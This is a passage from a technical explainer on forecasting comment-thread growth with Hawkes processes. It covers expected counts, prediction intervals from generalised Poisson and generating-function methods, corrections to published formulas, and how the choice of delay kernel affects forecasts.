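- The second counts direct replies that the post draws after T, along with their descendants. The subtraction inside the brackets removes descendants that arrive after the window closes.
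- The third counts the descendants that existing comments gain during the window. A comment of age aᵢ still has a share e^(−βaᵢ) of its direct replies to come, and D is the share of all the remaining descendants that arrive in time.

D is the same for old and new comments because the exponential distribution is memoryless. An old comment has fewer replies still to come, but they are spread over the coming hours in the same proportions as a new comment's.

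O'Brien and colleagues apply the formula to two invented histories of ten events, with T = 10 and r = 10. One has an event every hour from hour 0 to hour 9, and the other has events at hours 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 9.5, 9.6 and 9.8. Both use the same parameters as the three-comment example (λ0 = 0.1, ξ = 0.8 and β = 1/3), which give D = 0.487.

| | Evenly spaced | Late burst |
|---|---|---|
| Events seen by hour 10 | 10 | 10 |
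| Sum of e^(−βaᵢ) over the nine comments | 2.40 | 4.29 |
| Expected from new direct replies to the post | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Expected from existing comments | 4.67 | 8.35 |
| Expected total at hour 20 | 16.8 | 20.4 |

The two histories differ in only three comments, which come at hours 4, 6 and 7 in one and in the last half hour in the other. Moving them to the last half hour adds 3.7 comments to the forecast. The comment at hour 9.8 still has 94% of its direct replies to come, compared with 5% for the comment at hour 1. Both forecasts are averages over a wide range of possible outcomes.

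The subtraction in the second part matters over a window this short. *Flexible and Scalable Bayesian Modelling of Spatio-Temporal Hawkes Processes* (2026) assumes that the window's edges cut off very little and derives a simpler approximation, in which the expected number of events is the expected number of immigrants divided by 1 − ξ. Here the post is expected to draw one more direct reply in ten hours, so the approximation gives 5 comments instead of 2.08.

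A short window also makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the branching number. In the evenly spaced history, raising ξ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the total number of future descendants expected from existing comments from 9.6 to 21.6. The number expected in the next ten hours rises only from 4.7 to 6.1, because most of the extra descendants would arrive later.

### Following the forecast as time passes

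With an exponential kernel, a single running total can replace the full history in forecasting as well as in fitting. If the background is also constant, the future depends on the past only through the current intensity, as Rizoiu and colleagues point out. At hour 10 the intensity is 0.74 comments an hour in the evenly spaced history and 1.24 in the late burst. On average it then moves toward its long-run level, λ0/(1 − ξ) = 0.5, and the gap shrinks by a factor of e every 15 hours. The expected number of further comments is the area under that curve:

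λ0r/(1 − ξ) + (λ(T) − λ0/(1 − ξ)) × D/(β(1 − ξ))

This comes to 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 for the evenly spaced history and 5 + 5.4 = 10.4 for the late burst, as in the table. Two threads with the same parameters, count and current intensity get the same forecast, even if one had a burst yesterday and the other grew steadily. With a power-law kernel, however, the forecaster has to keep the age of every comment.

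Each new comment raises the forecast by the expected size of its subtree at the end of the window. *Functional calculus and martingale representation formula for integer-valued random measures* (2015) shows this for Hawkes processes in general. In the example, a comment arriving just after hour 10 raises the forecast for hour 20 by m_G(10), or 2.9, which counts the comment itself and an average of 1.9 descendants. A comment arriving at hour 19 would add only 1.3.

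The forecast falls between comments because expected replies have not appeared. If the evenly spaced thread stays silent from hour 10 to hour 11, the expected total at hour 20 drops from 16.8 to 14.9. If the model is right, the rises and falls cancel out on average, so nobody can use the thread's history to predict an average change in the forecast.

### A background rate that dies away

If the background rate is constant, the expected total for the evenly spaced history reaches about 93 one week after the post appeared and keeps growing, so forecasting the final size requires a background rate that declines toward zero.

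The simplest choice is μ(t) = Mαe^(−αt), where M is the expected total number of direct replies to the post and 1/α is their average delay. By time T, the post still has Me^(−αT) of them to come. With an exponential kernel for the comments, the expected final size is

n + [Me^(−αT) + ξ Σ e^(−βaᵢ)] / (1 − ξ)

O'Brien and colleagues treat the case M = 1, in which the post draws one direct reply on average. For a post that attracts more, a forecaster has to put M back into the formula. Their printed limit also leaves out the ξ before the sum, in both the preprint and the published article in *Physical Review E*. The factor belongs there because a comment draws ξ direct replies on average. Without it, the contribution from existing comments is too large by a factor of 1/ξ, which in the evenly spaced history means 12.0 further comments instead of 9.6.

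For a finite window, the contribution from the post's new direct replies and their descendants is

(Me^(−αT)/(1 − ξ)) × [1 − e^(−αr) − αξ(e^(−β(1−ξ)r) − e^(−αr))/(α − β(1 − ξ))]

provided that α differs from β(1 − ξ). The contribution from existing comments is the same as before. The published formula for this case has α(1 − ξ)r in one exponent where β(1 − ξ)r should stand. The correct exponent contains β because it describes how quickly subtrees grow, which depends on the delays between comments and their replies.

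With M = 1 and α = 0.1, the background rate still starts at 0.1 but now falls by about 10% an hour, so the expected number of direct replies to the post after hour 10 is 0.37.

| | Evenly spaced | Late burst |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total at hour 20, constant background | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Expected total at hour 20, decaying background | 15.2 | 18.9 |
| Expected final size, decaying background | 21.4 | 29.0 |

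Over ten hours, the choice of background changes either forecast by about 1.6 comments. Over a week, the forecast for the evenly spaced history is either 93 or 21 comments, depending on the background. The late burst adds 3.7 comments to the expected size at hour 20 and 7.6 to the expected final size.

The same method works for the Weibull background that Medvedev and colleagues fit to Reddit posts. If b is its time scale and k its shape, the post should receive another M × e^(−(T/b)^k) direct replies. The values of C(aᵢ) come from their lognormal kernel, and the expected final size is again n + R/(1 − ξ). They instead estimate it by averaging 50 simulated continuations of each thread, which adds random error. In the evenly spaced example, the existing comments should eventually gain 9.6 descendants, and an average over 50 simulations would estimate that number with a standard error of about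 2.

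## How is the prediction interval computed?

The prediction interval for a thread's final size comes from the predictive distribution, which has an exact formula in terms of the remaining direct replies R and the branching number ξ. There is no such formula for a window of limited length, but a computer can calculate the probabilities from a generating function.

### The size of one subtree

A new comment draws a Poisson number of direct replies with mean ξ, and so does each of those replies. The size of its subtree, counting the comment itself, then follows the Borel distribution:

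P(size = k) = (ξk)^(k−1) e^(−ξk) / k!

A subtree of k comments contains exactly k − 1 replies, because every comment except the first is a reply. Together, k comments receive a Poisson number of replies with mean ξk, so they receive exactly k − 1 with probability (ξk)^(k−1) e^(−ξk) / (k − 1)!. Only some of these cases form a tree of size k. With k = 2, the reply counts could be 1 and then 0, which makes a tree of two comments, or 0 and then 1, which ends the tree at the first comment. In general, exactly one of the k rotations of any such list of counts forms a complete tree, so we divide by k to get the probability of a subtree of size k, (ξk)^(k−1) e^(−ξk) / k!. This is the hitting time theorem, which *Delayed Hawkes birth-death processes* (2023) uses to find the sizes of Hawkes clusters.

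With ξ = 0.8, a subtree has one comment with probability 45%, two with probability 16% and three with probability 9%. The mean size is 5, but the variance is ξ/(1 − ξ)³ = 100, so the standard deviation is 10.

The memory kernel does not appear in the formula because it affects the final size only through R. *Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes* (2022) explains that the family-tree description determines a cluster's size without reference to time.

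The Borel distribution depends on reply counts being Poisson. *Delayed Hawkes birth-death processes* also covers events that differ in how many others they tend to trigger, and finds a different distribution of cluster sizes in that case. In Meagher and Friel's superspreading model with ψ = 1, subtrees would still average 5 comments, but the variance of their size would rise from 100 to 180.

### From one subtree to the whole thread

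The number of direct replies still to come is Poisson with mean R, and each of them starts a subtree. Finner, Kern and Scheer (2014), in *On some compound distributions with Borel summands*, prove that the total then follows the generalised Poisson distribution:

P(k further comments) = R(R + ξk)^(k−1) e^(−R−ξk) / k!

Their application is insurance, where one claim can lead to others. The proof first fixes the number of direct replies at m. By the same counting argument as before, the probability that the m subtrees they start contain k comments in total is m/k times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean ξk equals k − m. Averaging over m gives a sum that the binomial theorem reduces to the formula above.

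The mean is R/(1 − ξ), as in the long-run forecast. The variance is R times the average squared size of a subtree. That average is the squared mean, 1/(1 − ξ)², plus the variance, ξ/(1 − ξ)³, which add up to 1/(1 − ξ)³. The number of further comments therefore has

variance = R/(1 − ξ)³

A share ξ of this variance comes from the unpredictable sizes of the subtrees, and the rest from the unpredictable number of direct replies. If ξ = 0.8, knowing the exact number of direct replies in advance would remove only a fifth of the variance.

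### The interval for the final size

Take the evenly spaced history, with comments at hours 1 to 9 and the forecast made at hour 10, and suppose that the post itself draws no more direct replies. The existing comments should draw R = 0.8 × 2.40 = 1.92 more. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Further comments | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 7.9% |
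| 4 | 6.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 19.4% |
| 10 to 19 | 15.3% |
| 20 to 53 | 11.2% |
| 54 or more | 2.4% |

The mean is 9.6, the standard deviation is 15.5 and the median is 4. A few very large outcomes pull the mean upward, so the thread has a 71% chance of ending up below it.

To find the 95% interval, the forecaster adds up the probabilities of each number of further comments, starting from zero. The lower limit is the first number at which the running total reaches 2.5%, and the upper limit is the first at which it reaches 97.5%. Here the limits are 0 and 53, so the final size should lie between 10 and 63 events, including the post. The interval contains 97.6% of the probability, because zero has a probability of 14.6% and no lower number can be left out. Leaving out the full 5% at the top gives a shorter interval, from 0 to 38.

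A normal approximation, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, gives an interval from −21 to 40 further comments. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is too low because the chance of more than 40 further comments is 4.4% instead of the intended 2.5%. The standard deviation divided by the mean is 1/√(R(1 − ξ)), so the lower limit is positive only if R(1 − ξ) is above about 3.8. With ξ = 0.8, that requires 19 remaining direct replies, ten times as many as in this thread.

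With the decaying background used earlier, the post adds 0.37 to R, and the chance that the thread is already over falls from 15% to 10%.

For k = 200, the power (R + ξk)^(k−1) in the formula has 440 digits, which is too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Adding the logarithms of the factors and taking the exponential at the end avoids this problem.

### Generating functions for a limited window

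The Borel distribution describes the sizes of finished subtrees, but many subtrees are still growing at the end of a ten-hour window, and their sizes depend on when they started. O'Brien and colleagues account for this with probability generating functions.

A generating function stores a list of probabilities as the coefficients of a power series. If a subtree has one comment with probability 0.6 and two with probability 0.4, its generating function is 0.6x + 0.4x². For two independent such subtrees, the generating function of their total size is the square of that expression, 0.36x² + 0.48x³ + 0.16x⁴, so the total is two with probability 0.36, three with probability 0.48 and four with probability 0.16. Multiplication works because it adds the exponents, which are the sizes, and multiplies the probabilities.

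Let G(t; x) be the generating function for the size of a subtree t hours after its first comment. It satisfies

G(t; x) = x exp( ξ ∫₀ᵗ φ(w) [G(t − w; x) − 1] dw )

The x in front counts the first comment. A Poisson number with mean m has the generating function e^(m(x−1)). As in the equation for the average subtree size, the first comment receives an average of ξφ(w)dw replies around delay w, and each reply's subtree has t − w hours to grow. G(t − w; x) therefore replaces x in the Poisson function. Multiplying the functions for all the short intervals dw adds their exponents, which produces the integral.

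The forecast combines the subtrees in the same way. Let Λ(s) stand for μ(T + s) + ξ Σ φ(aᵢ + s), the rate of new direct replies in the formula for the expected count. The number of further comments in a window of length r has the generating function

F(x) = exp( ∫₀ʳ Λ(s) [G(r − s; x) − 1] ds )

O'Brien and colleagues multiply this by xⁿ to count the n events already seen. Their separate formula for direct replies to the post has an erroneous ξ in front of the background rate, but their combined formula is correct.

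The exponential kernel again allows a shortcut. For each x, the computer can solve one differential equation,

du/dt = β(xe^(ξu) − 1 − u), with u = 0 at t = 0

and then G(t; x) = xe^(ξu(t)). The existing comments contribute the factor exp(ξu(r) Σ e^(−βaᵢ)) to F. Their ages matter only through the same sum that appeared in the expected count.

### Recovering the probabilities

The probability of k further comments is 1/k! times the k-th derivative of F at x = 0. Because numerical differentiation becomes inaccurate for large k, O'Brien and colleagues use Cauchy's formula, which replaces the derivative with an average around a circle in the complex plane.

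Suppose the computer evaluates F at N equally spaced points on a circle around zero, divides each value by the k-th power of its point and averages the results. The division turns each term P(m)x^m in F into P(m)x^(m−k). Unless m − k is a multiple of N, the values of x^(m−k) are spread evenly around a circle and cancel in the average. The average is therefore P(k) plus contributions from P(k + N), P(k + 2N) and so on. These contributions are called the wrap-around error because the probabilities of counts too large for the grid affect the results for smaller counts.

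The full calculation has six steps:

1. Choose the number of points N, usually a power of 2, and the radius ρ of the circle, which is at most 1. The points are xⱼ = ρe^(2πij/N) for j = 0, 1, …, N − 1, where i is the square root of −1.
2. For each point, start from G(0; xⱼ) = xⱼ and solve the equation for G in small time steps up to t = r.
3. Use those values of G to calculate F(xⱼ). Points on opposite sides of the real axis have complex conjugate values, so about half of the points are enough.
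4. Apply a fast Fourier transform to calculate, for every k from 0 to N − 1,

   P(k) ≈ (ρ^(−k)/N) Σ F(xⱼ) e^(−2πijk/N)

5. Check that the mean agrees with the expected count, and repeat with twice as many points and smaller time steps to see whether the probabilities change.
6. Add up the probabilities from k = 0, find the counts at which the running total reaches 2.5% and 97.5%, and add n to each to get limits for the total size.

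The fast Fourier transform computes all N probabilities in about N log N operations, so most of the computation is solving for G at each point.

### How large the grid must be

On the unit circle, where ρ = 1, *Numerical Approximation of Probability Mass Functions Via the Inverse Discrete Fourier Transform* (2012) shows that the error in any one probability is at most the chance of a count of N or more. For the final size in the evenly spaced example, the exact formula gives these bounds:

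| Points N | Largest possible wrap-around error |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6% |
| 128 | 0.17% |
| 256 | 0.004% |
| 512 | 0.000004% |

A grid of 256 points makes the error from wrapped probability negligible. With only 64 points, the wrapped probability would distort the running total, even though the interval ends at 53.

*Pushy Random Walk on the Bethe lattice* (2026), which uses the same method for a problem in physics, suggests checking that the probabilities add up to 1 and that their mean is correct. On the unit circle, only the second check can detect wrap-around. The calculated probabilities always add up to F(1) = 1, because wrap-around moves probability to the wrong count without losing any. But it does change the mean, which with 64 points would be about 8.5 in the example instead of 9.6.

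A smaller circle reduces wrap-around, because it multiplies the unwanted P(k + N) by ρ^N. But the last step of the inversion divides by ρ^k, which can magnify other errors. Okada and Nishiura (2026), in *Computing total progeny distributions of multi-type Galton–Watson processes*, bound the total error for subtree sizes by

ρ^N + ε/ρ^k

where ε is the largest error in the calculated values of the generating function. The same bound holds for F. With N = 64 and ρ = 0.75, the first term is about 10⁻⁸. If rounding is the only other source of error and ε is about 10⁻¹⁶, the second term is also below 10⁻⁸ for every count on the grid. Sixty-four points are then enough to find the upper limit of 53. The probabilities on the grid add up to only 98.4%, and the missing 1.6% is the chance of a count of 64 or more.

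Okada and Nishiura's method also gives final sizes when reply counts are not Poisson. If g is the generating function of the number of direct replies, then the generating function G of a finished subtree's size satisfies G = x g(G). The computer starts with G = 0 and repeatedly substitutes the latest value into the right-hand side. Each round includes trees with one more generation. After m rounds the error is at most ρ^m, because a tree with more than m generations contains more than m comments.

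The grid must grow quickly as ξ approaches 1. For large k, each extra comment multiplies the generalised Poisson probability by about e^(−(ξ−1−log ξ)). This is a fall of 2.3% for ξ = 0.8 but only 0.13% for ξ = 0.95, so the second case needs up to 18 times as many points. A short prediction window reduces the number of points needed, because very large subtrees do not have time to develop.

### The chance of no further comments

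The chance of silence needs no inversion. Any further activity has to begin with a direct reply to the post or to a comment that already exists. The number of such replies in the window is Poisson, so the chance of getting none is e to the minus their expected number:

P(no further comments) = exp( −∫₀ʳ μ(T + s) ds − ξ Σ [C(aᵢ + r) − C(aᵢ)] )

Setting x = 0 in F gives the same result, because G(t; 0) = 0. For a constant background rate and an exponential kernel, the formula becomes

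exp( −λ0r − ξ(1 − e^(−βr)) Σ e^(−βaᵢ) )

O'Brien and colleagues write 1 + e^(−βr) where it should be 1 − e^(−βr), and their published article has the same mistake. Their general formula, one line earlier, gives the minus sign. The error is easiest to see at r = 0, where silence is certain but the printed version gives the evenly spaced thread only a 2% chance of silence.

| Window after hour 10 | Correct formula | Printed formula |
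|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 52% | 3% |
| 10 hours | 5.8% | 5.0% |

Both rows use the constant background rate of 0.1 direct replies an hour. The median wait for the next comment is about 65 minutes. In the late-burst history, the chance that no comment arrives for ten hours is 1.3%.

A quiet thread is not necessarily finished, and a busy one may finish soon. For the exponential kernel, Daw and Goel give an equation for the probability E(t) that a subtree has received its last comment by age t. With time in hours, it is

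dE/dt = βE(ξE − ξ − log E), with E(0) = e^(−ξ)

The equation for E(r) has no closed-form solution, but a computer can easily solve it numerically. With ξ = 0.8 and a mean delay of three hours, E(10) is 0.78. A comment of age aᵢ still has a share e^(−βaᵢ) of its expected direct replies to come, so the chance that its remaining activity ends within r hours is E(r) raised to the power e^(−βaᵢ). Multiplying these chances for the nine comments gives 0.78^2.40, or about 55%. If the post draws no more direct replies, the evenly spaced thread has a 15% chance of being over at hour 10 and a 55% chance by hour 20.

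### Approximating the distribution

Seismologists need the same calculation to forecast the number of aftershocks. Their usual model, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, is a Hawkes process in which larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. *Probability distribution of forecasts based on the ETAS model* (2017) derives a recursive approximation for the expected count and a generating function for the whole distribution. It describes the distribution as very complex and approximates it with a negative binomial, a two-parameter distribution for counts that vary more than a Poisson count.

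Such an approximation is safe in the comment-thread example with a ten-hour window and a constant background rate. Differentiating F twice gives a standard deviation of 5.7 around the mean of 6.8. A negative binomial with the same mean and standard deviation gives a 6.1% chance of no further comments, close to the exact 5.8%. Its 95% interval is 0 to 21 further comments.

It does less well for the final size, where the exact probabilities are available for comparison:

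| | Generalised Poisson | Negative binomial | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no further comment | 15% | 28% | – |
| Upper limit of the 95% interval | 53 | about 54 | 40 |

The negative binomial gives almost exactly the right upper limit, but its estimate of the probability that the thread is over is nearly twice the true value. It is good enough for an interval, but a website that wants to archive dead threads should use the exact formula for the probability of no more comments.

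Boudreau and St-Onge (2026), in *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series*, use a similar approximation for epidemics. They need the joint distribution of many daily or weekly counts, and the computation needed for exact inversion grows exponentially with the number of counts. They therefore calculate the means, variances and covariances from the generating function and fit a lognormal or normal distribution to them. In 1,000 simulated epidemics that began with about 100 cases on average, prediction intervals at levels from 5% to 95% contained very nearly the intended share of outcomes. When they used the same approximation to estimate the reproduction number, the epidemic counterpart of ξ, it was less reliable for daily data, partly because the fitted distributions represent low counts poorly. The same problem arises for a thread with two direct replies still to come,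 but its forecast concerns a single count, so exact inversion takes little computation.

For some earthquake models, matching the variance is impossible. *Statistics of seismic cluster durations* (Saichev and Sornette, 2017) derives a generating function for the aftershocks still to come after a main shock. In its model, the number of direct aftershocks of an earthquake of unknown size has a finite mean but an infinite variance, given typical parameter values and no upper limit on magnitude. The distribution still has quantiles, so a prediction interval exists.

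Their calculation also uses less information than the one for threads. It starts from the main shock alone and averages over the possible times of aftershocks so far, whereas O'Brien and colleagues use the observed time of every event.

### Reading the interval off simulated futures

The most common alternative in seismology is simulation. Forecasters usually estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, simulate many possible futures from them and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty of the forecast (Stockman, 2024). The US Geological Survey publishes its forecast distributions of aftershock counts as a fine grid of quantiles, according to *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts*. A reader can take an interval at almost any level from this grid.

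The forecaster would simulate 1,000 continuations of the thread, sort the counts and take roughly the 25th and the 975th as the limits. This works for any kernel and any distribution of reply counts, and it needs no complex numbers. The disadvantage is random error, which is largest in the tail, where the upper limit lies. In the final-size example, the true upper limit is 53, but the 975th count would usually fall between 45 and 65. With a million simulations, the error would usually be less than one comment.

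Running so many simulations takes a lot of computation, so seismologists have looked for faster methods. *A Deep Learning Application to Model the Full Distribution* describes a neural network that estimates the mean number of indirect aftershocks in an average of 813 microseconds, with no loss of accuracy compared with simulation. The follow-up work extends the network to the full distribution, assuming it is negative binomial. If the number of replies to each comment in a thread follows a Poisson distribution, the generalised Poisson formula gives the exact distribution of the thread's final size without simulation or training.

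## How does the choice of kernel change the forecast?

The kernel determines how many direct replies a comment can still expect and how soon they will come. It also affects the branching number that comes out of the fit. Modellers mostly use one of two kernels:

exponential: φ(t) = βe^(−βt)

shifted power law: φ(t) = βc^β (t + c)^(−1−β)

The symbol β has a different meaning in each formula. In the exponential kernel it is a rate, and the mean delay is 1/β. In the power-law kernel it is a dimensionless number that controls how quickly the tail decays, and c is a short time that keeps the kernel finite at t = 0.

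### Replies still to come

The area under the kernel beyond age a is the share of a comment's direct replies that are still to come at that age. It equals e^(−βa) for the exponential kernel and (c/(a + c))^β for the power law. O'Brien and colleagues simulate power-law threads with c = 0.01, using β = 0.3 in one case and β = 1 in another. With time in hours, c is 36 seconds, and the two kernels compare as follows with an exponential whose mean delay is three hours:

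| Kernel | Half of replies arrive within | Still to come at 10 hours | Still to come at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 3 hours | 2.1 hours | 3.6% | practically 0 |
| Power law, β = 0.3 | 5.4 minutes | 13% | 6% |
| Power law, β = 1 | 36 seconds | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Replies under a power-law kernel can be fast or slow, depending on β. With β = 1, almost every reply arrives within minutes, and a ten-hour-old comment has far fewer replies to come than under the exponential kernel. With β = 0.3, most replies are also quick, but a few arrive days later. Compared with this second power law, the exponential kernel predicts more future replies for comments younger than about 5.7 hours and fewer for older ones.

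Both power laws have an infinite mean delay, as does any power law with β of 1 or less, so the mean is a poor measure of how fast a thread grows.

### The same branching number with different kernels

Once ξ is fixed, the kernel affects the final size only through R, the remaining direct replies, because delays do not change how large a subtree eventually becomes. Two kernels that give the same R therefore give the same expected final size and prediction interval.

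The two ten-event histories used earlier show how much R can vary. The table gives the number of further comments expected from the existing ones, assuming ξ = 0.8 and no new direct replies to the post.

| Kernel | Evenly spaced, next 10 hours | Evenly spaced, eventually | Late burst, next 10 hours | Late burst, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 3 hours | 4.7 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 17.2 |
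| Power law, β = 0.3 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Power law, β = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The exponential kernel gives the largest forecasts because the comments are young. After one hour, a comment still has 72% of its replies to come under the exponential kernel, but only 25% under the power law with β = 0.3. The chance that the evenly spaced thread is already over, e^(−R), is 15% under the exponential kernel, 30% under the power law with β = 0.3 and 98% with β = 1.

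A long silence reverses the order of the forecasts. If the evenly spaced thread gets no comments between hour 9 and hour 100, the exponential kernel then predicts almost no further comments. The power law with β = 0.3 still predicts an average of 2.3 more, with a 37% chance of at least one. A website that archives quiet threads would therefore make very different decisions depending on the kernel.

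Within a limited window, the kernel also governs timing. In the evenly spaced thread, 49% of the eventual further comments arrive in the next ten hours under the exponential kernel, compared with about 20% under the power law with β = 0.3. New subtrees behave differently too:

| Age of subtree | Average size, exponential | Average size, power law with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.3 | 2.4 |
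| 10 hours | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 hours | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Under the power law, a subtree grows quickly at first and then takes a very long time to finish. O'Brien and colleagues derive that the gap between the average size and its final value shrinks exponentially with an exponential kernel, but only as fast as the share of replies still to come with a heavy-tailed one. For a new subtree with ξ = 0.8, the gap is eventually about 20 times that share, and after six weeks the average is still about 0.6 comments below its final value of 5.

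The rapid start has a simple approximation. For times much shorter than c, the power-law kernel stays close to β/c, so with a constant background rate λ0 the expected size of a new thread is about

1 + (cλ0/(ξβ)) × (e^(ξβt/c) − 1)

The preprint by O'Brien and colleagues has β/(ξc) in the exponent, but the term should be ξβ/c. The printed formula implies that threads grow faster when comments attract fewer replies. With c at 36 seconds, the approximation holds only for the first few seconds.

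### Why only the exponential kernel forgets

With an exponential kernel and a constant background, a forecast needs only the current intensity, not the age of each comment. This is called the Markov property. It holds because e^(−β(a+s)) equals e^(−βa) times e^(−βs), where a is a comment's age now and s is the time ahead, so age changes the height of the curve but not its shape.

Under a power law, the time until half of a comment's remaining replies have arrived depends on the comment's age a, and equals (a + c)(2^(1/β) − 1). With β = 0.3, that is 5.4 minutes for a new comment and 91 hours for one that is ten hours old. With the exponential kernel, it is 2.1 hours at any age. Two power-law threads with the same current intensity can therefore have different futures, because the reply rate from a single new comment falls faster than the rate from many old ones.

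The Markov property also makes simulation faster. Rizoiu and colleagues describe a method for exponential kernels that draws two independent waiting times, one for the constant background and one for the fading excitation, and uses the shorter as the wait for the next event. The computation grows in proportion to the number of events. For other kernels they describe thinning, which proposes event times at too high a rate and then rejects some of them. Each proposal requires a sum over all earlier events, so the computation grows with the square of the number of events.

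### The fitted branching number changes too

In practice the forecaster must estimate ξ, and the exposure used in that estimate depends on the kernel. Suppose that five of the nine comments in the evenly spaced thread are replies to other comments:

| Kernel | Exposure | Fitted ξ | Further comments eventually expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 3 hours | 6.6 | 0.76 | 7.5 |
| Power law, β = 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
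| Power law, β = 1 | 9.0 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

A kernel that leaves more replies to come also lowers the exposure, which raises the branching number, so the forecast has both more direct replies and larger subtrees. The exponential forecast is 1.6 times the forecast for β = 0.3 when ξ is fixed at 0.8, and 2.5 times when ξ is fitted separately for each kernel.

The difference was much larger in the New York Times retweet cascade that Rizoiu and colleagues use as their example. The power-law kernel predicted 216 tweets, close to the true 219, while the exponential kernel predicted 1,603.

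The exponential kernel gave the larger forecast because it multiplied the number of direct retweets still to come by 333, compared with 12.5 under the power law. The number it multiplied was smaller. Its fitted mean delay was 185 seconds, so a ten-minute-old tweet had only 4% of its direct retweets still to come, compared with 20% under the power law. The two forecasts imply about five more direct retweets under the exponential kernel and about fifteen under the power law.

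This is the opposite of the pattern in the comment thread, where the kernel with more replies to come also had the higher branching number. The reason is probably how the model uses follower counts. It assumes that a tweet by someone with m followers attracts retweets in proportion to m^b, and it calculates the branching number by averaging m^b over a power-law distribution of followers. That average becomes infinite if b is too large, and the published parameters put both fits very close to the limit. Lowering only b, by just 0.001, in the power-law fit would reduce the branching number from 0.92 to about 0.3. The fitting procedure also required the branching number to stay below 1, which may be why the exponential estimate stopped at 0.997. The example shows why forecasts near the critical point need caution, but I would not treat it as a reliable comparison of the two kernels.

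Larger comparisons on retweets also favour the power law. *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction* (2016) compares three kernels and finds that the power law consistently performs best. *Modeling Information Cascades with Self-exciting Processes via Generalized Epidemic Models* (2019) uses a Hawkes process with a finite population of users. In two collections of cascades, the observed final sizes were more probable under the power-law fit than under the exponential one. The paper suggests that the power law's long tail helps explain the few very large cascades. In the standard model, however, long delays alone cannot make a cascade larger, so the advantage may come from the other parameters, whose fitted values change with the kernel.

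Without reply links, a power-law kernel can make the estimate of the branching number worse. *Estimation of the Hawkes Process With Renewal Immigration Using the EM Algorithm* (2014) simulates data with a true branching number of 0.5 and immigrants that arrive in bursts, then fits models that wrongly assume a Poisson background. The median estimate was too high by 0.17 with an exponential kernel and 0.31 with a power law. An immigrant and its descendants should total 2 events on average, but these estimates imply about 3 and 5. This may be because a long-tailed kernel can link events that are far apart in time, so more of the background's burstiness can be counted as self-excitation.

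Even the choice between two power-law kernels affects the forecast. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* simulates data with one approximate form of the power law and fits another. The estimated branching number was too low by up to about 0.07. If the true value were 0.8, an error of that size would reduce the estimated average branch size from 5 events to 3.7.

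*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) estimates the branching ratio ξ without choosing a kernel, using the mean and variance of the number of events in long time windows. In a steady process, the variance divided by the mean approaches 1/(1 − ξ)² as the windows get longer, so ξ is about 1 − √(mean/variance). If windows contain 100 events on average with a variance of 2,500, the estimate is 0.8. The windows must be long compared with the delays between events and those they trigger, and Herrera-Marín shows that they must be much longer when the delays have a power-law tail. If the tail exponent is 0.3, halving the bias requires windows about ten times as long.

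A single thread dies out, so it is not a steady process. But a forum has thousands of finished threads, and the number of replies per comment in them gives ξ without a kernel. A forecaster who takes ξ from comparable finished threads needs the kernel only for R and the timing, so the two effects cannot reinforce each other.

### What delays look like in real discussions

Real reply delays often fit neither of the two standard kernels. Medvedev and colleagues model direct replies to Reddit posts with a Weibull curve, which works well for the first 36 hours, when the reply rate rises as a power law and then falls exponentially. They found no clear pattern after that, possibly because they had combined many posts with different time scales. Their lognormal curve suits replies to comments because the rate of those replies has no sharp exponential cutoff at long delays.

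In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. Its tail is heavier than an exponential's but eventually thinner than any power law's. For example, with a lognormal kernel whose median is one hour and mean is three hours, 6% of replies take more than ten hours and 0.09% take more than 100. With an exponential kernel of the same mean, 3.6% take more than ten hours and practically none take more than 100.

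A study of the discussion site Slashdot, *Homogeneous temporal activity patterns in a large online communication space* (2007), also found a roughly lognormal shape, for example in a thread with 1,341 comments. But it measured the time from the post to every comment, including replies to other comments. This shape describes the whole thread's activity, which combines the background rate with several generations of replies, so a forecaster should not use it as a kernel.

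On r/ireland, the distribution of reply delays depends on the time of day. Meagher and Friel found that delays were roughly exponential for posts and comments made between 12:00 and 14:00, but had the second, morning peak mentioned earlier for those made just after midnight. They model both patterns by multiplying an exponential kernel by an activity curve that repeats every 24 hours. Averaged over the day, the mean delay is about four hours for replies to a post and three hours for replies to a comment.

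This daily cycle changes the number of replies as well as their timing. A comment made late at night loses much of its chance of a reply by morning, because most readers are asleep while it is new. Meagher and Friel estimate an average thread size of about 4 for posts made between 04:00 and 12:00, and about 2.5 for posts made between 15:00 and 02:00. A kernel that integrates to 1 at every hour of the day could not reproduce this difference unless ξ also varied.

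Delays also depend on what people are writing. *Structure and dynamics of growing networks of Reddit threads* (2024) studies AITA, a Reddit forum where users judge who was in the wrong in a dispute. Average response times were between 10,000 and 100,000 seconds, or about 3 to 28 hours. Replies to other comments took longer when they contained a verdict. The study excluded delays more than two standard deviations from the mean, so its data are of little use for choosing between a lognormal and a power-law tail.

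The tail of a response-time distribution is easy to misjudge by eye. An earlier analysis of e-mail reported that response times follow a power law with an exponent of about 1. *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* tested this claim on 724 users over 83 days, using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and Bayesian model selection. When all the data were included, the power law, even in a truncated form, had a probability of practically zero compared with the lognormal. The records did not show which messages were replies, so both analyses had to infer this from who wrote to whom.

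### How to choose

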